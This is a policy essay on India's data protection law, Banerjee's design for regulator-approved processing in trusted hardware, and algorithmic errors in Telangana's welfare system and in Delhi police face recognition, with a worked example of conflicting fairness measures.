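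His main objections still apply to the Act. It defines a "lawful purpose" as any purpose "not expressly forbidden by law". The government may use the data a woman gives for a maternity benefit to assess her for other benefits, and it needs no consent to process data for any function it has under any law. The Act requires "appropriate technical and organisational measures", a phrase he had already called inadequate, but it does not require anyone to approve a program before it runs. Rules issued in 2025 do require the most significant data holders, which the government designates, to check that their algorithms are unlikely to endanger people's rights, but the holders do the checking themselves.

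The exemptions for the state go further. Under *Section 17(2) in The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (Indian Kanoon, 2023), the central government can exempt any state body from the Act on grounds that include national security and public order. In *Government Exemptions and the Balance between Privacy and State Interests* (2026), the law firm ELP describes "a regulatory vacuum" in which people whose data such a body holds would have no notice, no purpose limitation, no individual rights and no regulator to complain to. Banerjee's design could in principle cover a police or intelligence database, because its rules can rely on official approval instead of the person's consent. The Act, by contrast, allows the government to leave such a database without any outside check.

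### Who enforces the Act in late 2026

The Act's regulator, the Data Protection Board, acts on complaints and penalises breaches. The IT ministry appoints its members, as The Hindu (2025) reported, and also oversees UIDAI. Siddiqui (2026), in *Is India's Data Protection Board Independent Enough To Protect You?*, treats the Act as an exception to the common belief that a law creating a regulator also makes it independent. The Board also cannot open an inquiry until someone brings the matter to it, according to the Wadhwani Foundation's *Why India’s Data Protection Board requires more scaffolding*. This is a serious limitation if Banerjee is right that victims often don't know what has happened to them.

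As of December 2026, most of this has yet to take effect. The government is bringing the Act into force in three stages. The provisions that create the Board took effect in November 2025. Those for registering consent managers, companies through which people can give and withdraw consent, followed in November 2026. The duties on data holders, the rights of individuals, the exemptions and the penalties start only in May 2027, as Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Enforcement of the DPDP Act and Notification of the DPDP Rules* confirms.

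The Board still had no chairperson or members on 14 November 2026, six months after the ministry invited applications, according to *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (Hindustan Times, 2026). That day the government announced that companies could apply to become consent managers, according to *Personal data protection* (IANS, 2026). *DPDP Dilemma* (Verma, 2026) points out that they have to apply to the Board. Courts had meanwhile been referring litigants to the Board, according to *India's Data Protection Board* (Chaudhary, 2026).

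One part of the Act took effect at once, an amendment to India's freedom of information law that makes it easier for officials to refuse a request on the ground that it concerns personal information. People who want to know how a government system treats them therefore lost some access to records 18 months before they gain any enforceable rights over their data. The amendment is among the provisions being challenged in the Supreme Court, which in October 2026 set a hearing for 17 November and asked for responses to a request to suspend the disputed provisions, according to Hindustan Times' *Data protection law challenge* (2026).

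### Prior approval or penalties

A regulator that waits for complaints and then imposes penalties can concentrate on the worst cases, and companies can launch a service without asking permission. But a fine deters only in proportion to the chance of getting caught. The largest fine under the Act is 2.5 billion rupees. If the Board learned of one misuse in a thousand, the expected fine for each misuse would be at most 2.5 million rupees, which a large company could easily afford. Fines deter the central government even less, because the money goes into its own main account.

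The case for prior approval is therefore strongest where people cannot refuse to hand over their data and the state might misuse it. The case is much less obvious for an online shop. Banerjee's 2018 submission similarly proposes a central regulator for essential state systems such as Aadhaar and income tax, while private companies could have their own independent regulators.

Approving programs in advance would still be expensive. Suppose 1,000 public systems each ran ten programs and updated them monthly. The regulator would face 120,000 reviews a year, and at one working week per review it would need about 2,400 reviewers. It could approve small updates without a full review, but a small update could hide a change of purpose. Delays would also weaken security, because an agency could not repair a flaw until the regulator had approved the repair.

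The design also needs the regulator's server to be available every time someone accesses data. Banerjee had criticised ration shops for depending on a live connection, but in his design a network failure could keep a doctor from seeing a patient's record. He recognised part of this danger in 2018, when he warned against a regulator so "paralytic with inertia" that it stifles innovation. The 2020 paper doesn't estimate cost or speed, and says the design's performance and usability need detailed evaluation.

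### Weaknesses of trusted hardware

The hardware problem is more fundamental. Cloud customers use trusted hardware to keep data secret from the company that runs the servers. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* that AMD's version, SEV-SNP, protects against the software the company controls. It still relies on whoever houses the machine not to attack the chips physically. In Banerjee's design, the agency houses the machines, and its insiders are the people he wants to stop.

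Such attacks are practical. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which the attacker fits a device between a memory module and its slot and extracts secrets from the protected area. A tightly guarded data centre is harder to attack this way, but guards offer less protection against the agency here because it employs them.

Other attacks use software alone and need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports one that extracts the secret on which signed fingerprints depend in AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors. An agency with such a secret could run an altered program, send the regulator the approved program's fingerprint and receive genuine keys.

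Agrawal and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that SGX had serious weaknesses and that some of their techniques needed strengthening. They assume that agencies keep their own machines. Housing the machines with a third party that answers to neither the agency nor the regulator would be an obvious improvement, because the agency would then need outside help to cheat.

### A dependent regulator and a bad purpose

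The paper also assumes that the agency and the regulator do not collude. Together they hold the data and the keys, so the encryption protects nobody if they cooperate. The authors partly address this by running the regulator's own software in trusted hardware and dividing the payment system among several regulators, but some of these are the banks' internal regulators, whose independence is doubtful. Software checks also cannot help if the regulator's leaders approve a program because a minister wants it. A board like India's, whose members the IT ministry appoints, would therefore be poorly suited to hold the keys to Aadhaar.

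Even an independent regulator could approve a harmful system. The Election Commission's discrepancy software would have flagged the same voters if it had run inside sealed hardware. The 2020 paper says its architecture applies only after a regulatory analysis has established that a system is useful and proportionate, but it does not explain how to carry out that analysis. Banerjee criticised the government's draft for the same omission in 2023.

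As an example, the paper sketches a compulsory contact-tracing app that records everyone's location every few minutes and sends it, encrypted, to a central server, where approved programs find the contacts of infected people. The authors argue that apps which keep data on the phone give up too much, such as the ability to locate hotspots. Yet two months earlier Banerjee had recommended a voluntary app of that kind, and in May he had argued that GPS was too imprecise for tracing contacts. The new design addresses many of his worries about misuse of the data but not the GPS errors, and the paper explicitly sets aside the question of effectiveness.

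### What an auditor could learn about an AI system

If the tax department used a model to choose which returns to investigate, an auditor could, under Banerjee's design, establish which version ran on a given day, which kinds of records it read, who requested the result and under what authority. If the department had promised not to use medical records, the auditor could check the log to see whether it had kept that promise. Training a model also involves reading data, so the same log could cover the records used to train it.

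The fingerprint would have to include the model's learned parameters as well as its code, since the same code with different parameters can select different people. If the model kept learning from new returns, its fingerprint would change constantly, so the department would have to freeze each version for approval.

The auditor could not learn from any of this whether the model picks the right returns. Asad and colleagues write that the signed fingerprint "proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct". The regulator is supposed to assess fairness before approval, but a model that looked fair on last year's data may do badly on this year's. To measure its errors, the department would have to investigate a random sample of all returns, including ones the model had not picked, and compare the results with the model's choices. The log would prove that the version being tested was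 the one in use.

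## Machine learning in welfare and policing: explanation, liability and India's AI policy

No one could tell from the logs in Banerjee's design whether a model picks the right people. In his articles on AI, he explains why this is hard to establish.

### Reliability after deployment

In his June 2025 article for The India Forum, Banerjee traces AI's lack of correctness guarantees largely to the way developers test it. They usually test a model on data held back from the same collection they used to train it. The result predicts how well the model will work only if the people and conditions it is later used on resemble those in the collection, and they often don't, because equipment and populations change.

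The operators often can't measure the new error rate either, because they would need to know which decisions were correct. A welfare office that cancels a family's ration card does not learn that the family was poor unless somebody visits.

Banerjee is also sceptical that a human supervisor solves the problem. He cites research on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgment, which affects even doctors and pilots. Machines also make mistakes that people would not. In a well-known experiment, adding a little noise to a picture of a panda made a classifier label it a gibbon, although the picture looked much the same to a person. A supervisor's sense of which cases are difficult is therefore a poor guide to which ones need checking.

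Banerjee's remedy is to measure carefully after deployment, but he concedes that many sites lack the money or expertise to do so. A state government has less excuse, because it can send someone to visit a sample of households.

Some of Banerjee's earlier doubts are now out of date. In *The conundrum of ChatGPT* (2023), he questioned whether language models could ever learn deductive reasoning from examples. A year later, in *Can machines think?* (2024), he cited ChatGPT's trouble with the basic logic of numbers as evidence that they had not. The example applied to the chatbots of the time, but no longer holds for later models. In May 2026 Banerjee wrote that AI can produce code but "cannot, in any substantive sense, certify its correctness". This is too strong, because a model can write a proof of correctness for a separate program to check. But such a proof needs an exact statement of what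 the code should do, and nobody can write one for recognising a face in a blurred video.

### Explanation and challenge

*Can machines think?* also contains his main argument for explanation. Banerjee argues that observing a machine's behaviour cannot settle whether it is intelligent, because many different internal mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. At a conference in 2026 he called modern AI systems largely unexplainable and named their reliability as one of the main concerns in critical decisions, according to Ashoka University's *Ashoka’s Centre for Social and Behaviour Change Launches ‘AI, Behaviour, and Impact’*. If the state could use only fully explainable models, it could use very few modern ones.

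In *Learning to trust AI demands that we shift our scrutiny* (2026), the technology lawyer Rahul Matthan accepts that it seems reasonable for someone refused a loan by an algorithm to want an explanation, but he doubts that policy should require models to be explainable.

Much of this disagreement matters less in decisions about ration cards. A claimant needs to know which record counted against her, which rule the office applied, and who can correct a mistake, but rarely how a model's parameters produced a score. If she learns from a letter that the transport department lists her husband as a car owner, she can respond even if the software that made the match is opaque. An explanation of the model is more useful to an auditor, who has to find out whether the model makes the same mistake thousands of times.

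Banerjee has not set out what notice or hearing a person should get. He comes close to the subject in *Digital surveillance and Constitutional morality* (Banerjee, 2021), an article about computer evidence and spyware. He discusses reports by the forensics firm Arsenal Consulting that somebody had planted incriminating files on the computers of activists who were later jailed. He argues that independent experts should be able to verify much of the firm's analysis, and that courts should admit this kind of evidence. On this view, an accused person must be able to challenge digital evidence with her own experts.

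In the same article, Banerjee accepted that the state may need some surveillance, but only within the law and under the kind of advance controls he had proposed for personal data. If officials bypassed those controls, he thought only resistance inside their organisations and public outrage could deter them.

### Who should be liable

In *The conundrum of ChatGPT*, Banerjee asks whether responsibility for a chatbot's mistakes lies with the company that made it, the people whose writing trained it, or the user. He leaves the question open, but calls it "simplistic and deeply problematic" to treat such products as just tools that users are responsible for using well.

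Banerjee has not said how to divide liability for a government system among the vendor, the department and the official. To avoid blame, the vendor can say that its software only made suggestions, the department can say that it relied on the vendor's accuracy figures, and the official can say that he followed what the screen showed.

There is a good case for making the department answer to the person harmed. She has no contract with the vendor and may not know its name, while the department chose what to do with the software's output. The department could recover its losses from the vendor, provided their contract specified an error rate. Making officials personally liable could discourage them from overriding the software if they thought that was riskier than following its output.

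### Why measures of fairness conflict

Banerjee's most technical objection is that it may be impossible for any model to treat all groups fairly. He relies on theoretical work from 2016 and 2017 by Alexandra Chouldechova and by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which he also cites in *Digitalisation, AI and Society*.

Suppose a model flags welfare claims as fraudulent. For any group of claimants, let:

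- p be the base rate, the share of claims that really are fraudulent;
- TPR be the true positive rate, the share of fraudulent claims that the model flags;
- FPR be the false positive rate, the share of honest claims that the model flags; and
- PPV be the positive predictive value, the share of flagged claims that really are fraudulent.

These quantities are tied together:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR

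The formula follows from counting flags. Among N claims, the model correctly flags TPR × p × N. For each correct flag, it makes (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones. The false positive rate is the number of wrong flags divided by the number of honest claims, (1−p) × N.

Now take two groups of 1,000 claims and a model with a PPV and a TPR of 0.8 in both.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 500 | 200 |
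| Fraudulent claims flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Honest claims | 500 | 800 |
| Honest claims flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The model catches the same share of fraud in each group, and its flags are equally likely to be right, but an honest claimant in the group with more fraud is four times as likely to be flagged. To lower her risk to 5% while still catching 80% of the fraud, the model could flag only 25 honest claims in her group. About 94% of its flags there would then be right, against 80% in the other group. The share of fraud caught, the reliability of flags and the risk to honest claimants can all be equal across the groups only if both have the same rate of fraud or the model never flags an honest claim.

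Banerjee's claim that fairness for all groups is in general impossible is stronger than the mathematical result, which is that several reasonable measures of fairness can't all be met at once. A government can still choose one and try to meet it. In welfare, the false positive rate is the natural choice because false positives cause honest claimants to lose their food. Banerjee's preference for completeness over soundness also supports this choice.

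He also has concerns that do not depend on the theorem. Deleting caste or religion from the data does not prevent discrimination, because other details can stand in for them. As with fingerprint failures, a low average error rate can hide a high one for a small group. *Artificial Intelligence and Fairness*, from the Ashoka University centre where he works, therefore calls for standards for monitoring bias after deployment and for precise error models of the underlying data.

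### Samagra Vedika

Banerjee does not appear to have written about Telangana's welfare software or face recognition in Delhi. The assessments below apply his criteria but are not his own.

Telangana, a state in southern India, uses a system called Samagra Vedika to decide which households look too well off for subsidised food and other benefits. It links records from different departments, such as vehicle and property registers. These records often lack a common identifier, so the software compares names, addresses and other details to estimate whether two entries describe the same person. If a ration card holder seems to own a car, the system marks the household as ineligible.

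Between 2014 and 2019, the state cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards and rejected about 142,000 new applications without notice, according to Al Jazeera's *How an algorithm denied food to thousands of poor in India's Telangana* (2024). Those totals do not show how many of the decisions came from Samagra Vedika. Bismillah Bee's family lost its rations after the software apparently confused her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali.

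The state initially defended the cancellations by calling the people it had removed fraudulent claimants and pointing to the money saved. In 2022 the Supreme Court ordered officials to check the cancelled cards in the field. Al Jazeera reports that at least 7.5% of the cards officials had rechecked were wrongly cancelled.

More than nine in ten of the rechecked cancellations were correct, but if the same rate held for all 1.86 million cards, about 140,000 households would have lost their food by mistake. The true number could be higher or lower, because the rechecked cards were not a random sample.

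Banerjee's use case analysis would also cover what happens after a wrong match. If officials had written to each family before cancelling its card, a wrongly matched family would usually have needed only to visit an office. Without notice, families lost their rations until they could prove that they did not own a car, and Al Jazeera found that officials often believed the software even when families offered proof. The harm done by the same matching program can therefore vary greatly with the procedure around it.

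Telangana's IT department refused a request for the source code, saying that the vendor, Posidex Technologies, held rights over it. The code would have helped an auditor, but Bee needed only the car's registration number, which she could have used to show that the car belonged to somebody else.

### Face recognition by the Delhi Police

The Delhi Police obtained face recognition software after a 2018 High Court order about finding missing children. They later used it to look for suspects, notably after the riots of February 2020, in which 53 people died, most of them Muslim. When the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, asked what authority they had for this, the police cited the order about missing children, according to The Caravan. Banerjee would call this a failure of purpose limitation.

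The Pulitzer Center's *As AI Took Over Policing in Delhi, Who Bore the Brunt?* (2025), an investigation with the Indian news site The Wire, describes how Delhi police run facial recognition searches. An officer compares a face from a photograph or video with a database. The software returns possible matches, each with a similarity score, and the officer picks one. The police treat a score above 80% as a positive match. If the score is lower, they require other evidence but can still investigate the person.

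A similarity score of 80% does not mean an 80% chance that the match is right. Suppose the software wrongly matches one face in 10,000 at the chosen threshold. A search of 100,000 photographs would then produce about ten innocent lookalikes. The officer would have about 11 names if the culprit was also in the database, and only wrong names if he was not.

The published accuracy figures do not show how often this happens. The police told the High Court in 2018 that the software was 2% accurate, and by 2019 accuracy had fallen below 1%. The ministry responsible for children acknowledged that the software could not reliably tell boys from girls. Those figures come from the search for missing children, whose faces change as they grow, so they may not apply to adult suspects. Innefu Labs, one of the vendors, advertises 99.7% accuracy, but the police have not disclosed any rate for their own investigations.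 After a leak of Covid vaccination data, Banerjee (2023), in *Missing rigour and due diligence*, responded to official assurances that the database was still secure by asking "from what?" Accuracy figures raise a similar question about which images they were measured on, because a system that works on passport photographs may fail on footage of a dim alley filmed from above.

In the riot cases, the Pulitzer Center found that police had identified some people from side views or from behind. One man, whom its report calls Ali, spent more than four and a half years in jail awaiting trial. His lawyer says the man throwing stones in the crucial video wore different clothes. Another accused man says the person police identified as him was at least five inches taller. No court has yet ruled on either match. Judges granting bail in several cases left the validity of the video analysis to be decided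 at trial, though they have granted bail to 27 of the 29 people accused in the same murder case and discharged one.

It is also unclear how many arrests depended on the software. In March 2020 the home minister said the software had identified 1,922 perpetrators. According to The Caravan, 137 arrests resulted over the next year. The police later said they had used the technology in more than 750 riot cases, which could mean anything from generating a lead to supplying the main evidence. Media reports say that more than 80% of the riot cases decided so far have ended in acquittal or discharge. Prosecutions fail for many reasons, so this poor record for the police is not a measure of how often the software matched the wrong person.

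The police say the law allows an investigator to explore all available information. That is a reasonable defence of using face recognition to find leads, which is how a 2024 police manual describes its use after a riot. But the special prosecutor argued in court that the image software was sufficient to establish the right person's identity. The same manual calls for prompt identification parades, in which a witness has to pick the suspect out from among similar-looking people. Pulitzer Center found none in court documents covering at least 50 accused.

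People may never find out that the software identified them. Lawyers told the investigation that the police have no legal duty to disclose its use. To contest a match, the accused would need the original image, the full list of candidates with their scores, and the software's error rate on comparable footage. The list might be the most useful, because it could show that a stranger had scored almost as high.

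The errors may also affect some groups more than others. In a 2021 paper, the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy predicted that the technology would "almost inevitably disproportionately affect Muslims", because Muslims are overrepresented in the more heavily policed parts of Delhi. The paper did not measure error rates, but the disparity could arise even if the software recognised Muslim faces as accurately as others. If cameras film one neighbourhood twice as often and the police search the footage, its residents face about twice as many chances of a false match.

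### The AI Governance Guidelines

In November 2025 the IT ministry published the India AI Governance Guidelines, which are not binding. A committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras, drafted them. Several of their seven principles are close to Banerjee's concerns, including clear allocation of responsibility, explanations that users and regulators can understand, and fairness. But another principle, "innovation over restraint", favours responsible innovation over caution when other things are equal.

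The drafters concluded that India did not need a separate AI law for now. They argued that laws on information technology, data protection, consumer rights and crime already cover many of the harms, and that the government could amend particular laws where it found gaps. Someone who uses AI to impersonate another person, for instance, is already committing an offence. A broad statute could quickly go out of date, and small Indian firms would find it harder to comply with than large foreign ones. The drafters also saw a drawback to restraint, which could delay useful services in health, farming and education.

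Banerjee shares much of that hope. In The India Forum he imagines AI telling people about welfare schemes aloud in their own dialects. But he wants evidence that such systems are reliable before they reach the public. The Guidelines rely largely on voluntary safeguards and on learning from reported incidents. Banerjee and Gupta had earlier asked for "principled design and planning, not band-aid solutions after the fact".

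The Guidelines are more specific about liability than Banerjee is. They propose that responsibility depend on what each party does, how risky the use is and whether the party took due care. This leaves open who compensates a family when a vendor's software makes a bad match and a department acts on it without checking.

Banerjee does not appear to have responded to the Guidelines. Ashoka University's list of his work includes no reply, but the list is incomplete, as it omits his May 2026 article on education. He published *The Trust Deficit In Artificial Intelligence* on News18 the month after the India Forum piece, almost four months before the Guidelines came out.

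Existing law protects people less well against the state than against companies. It eventually helped in Telangana, where the Supreme Court ordered the field checks, but only years after the first families had lost their cards. The Delhi police told an applicant that no specific rule governed their use of face recognition and that they had not taken legal advice before buying it. The Data Protection Act does little to make up for this because of its delayed start and its exemptions for the state.

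The drafters' best arguments for light regulation also concern companies more than government departments. A start-up may abandon a product if it has to wait a year for approval. Requiring a welfare office to write to a family before cancelling its ration card, or the police to tell an accused person about a face match, would not delay AI developers in this way.
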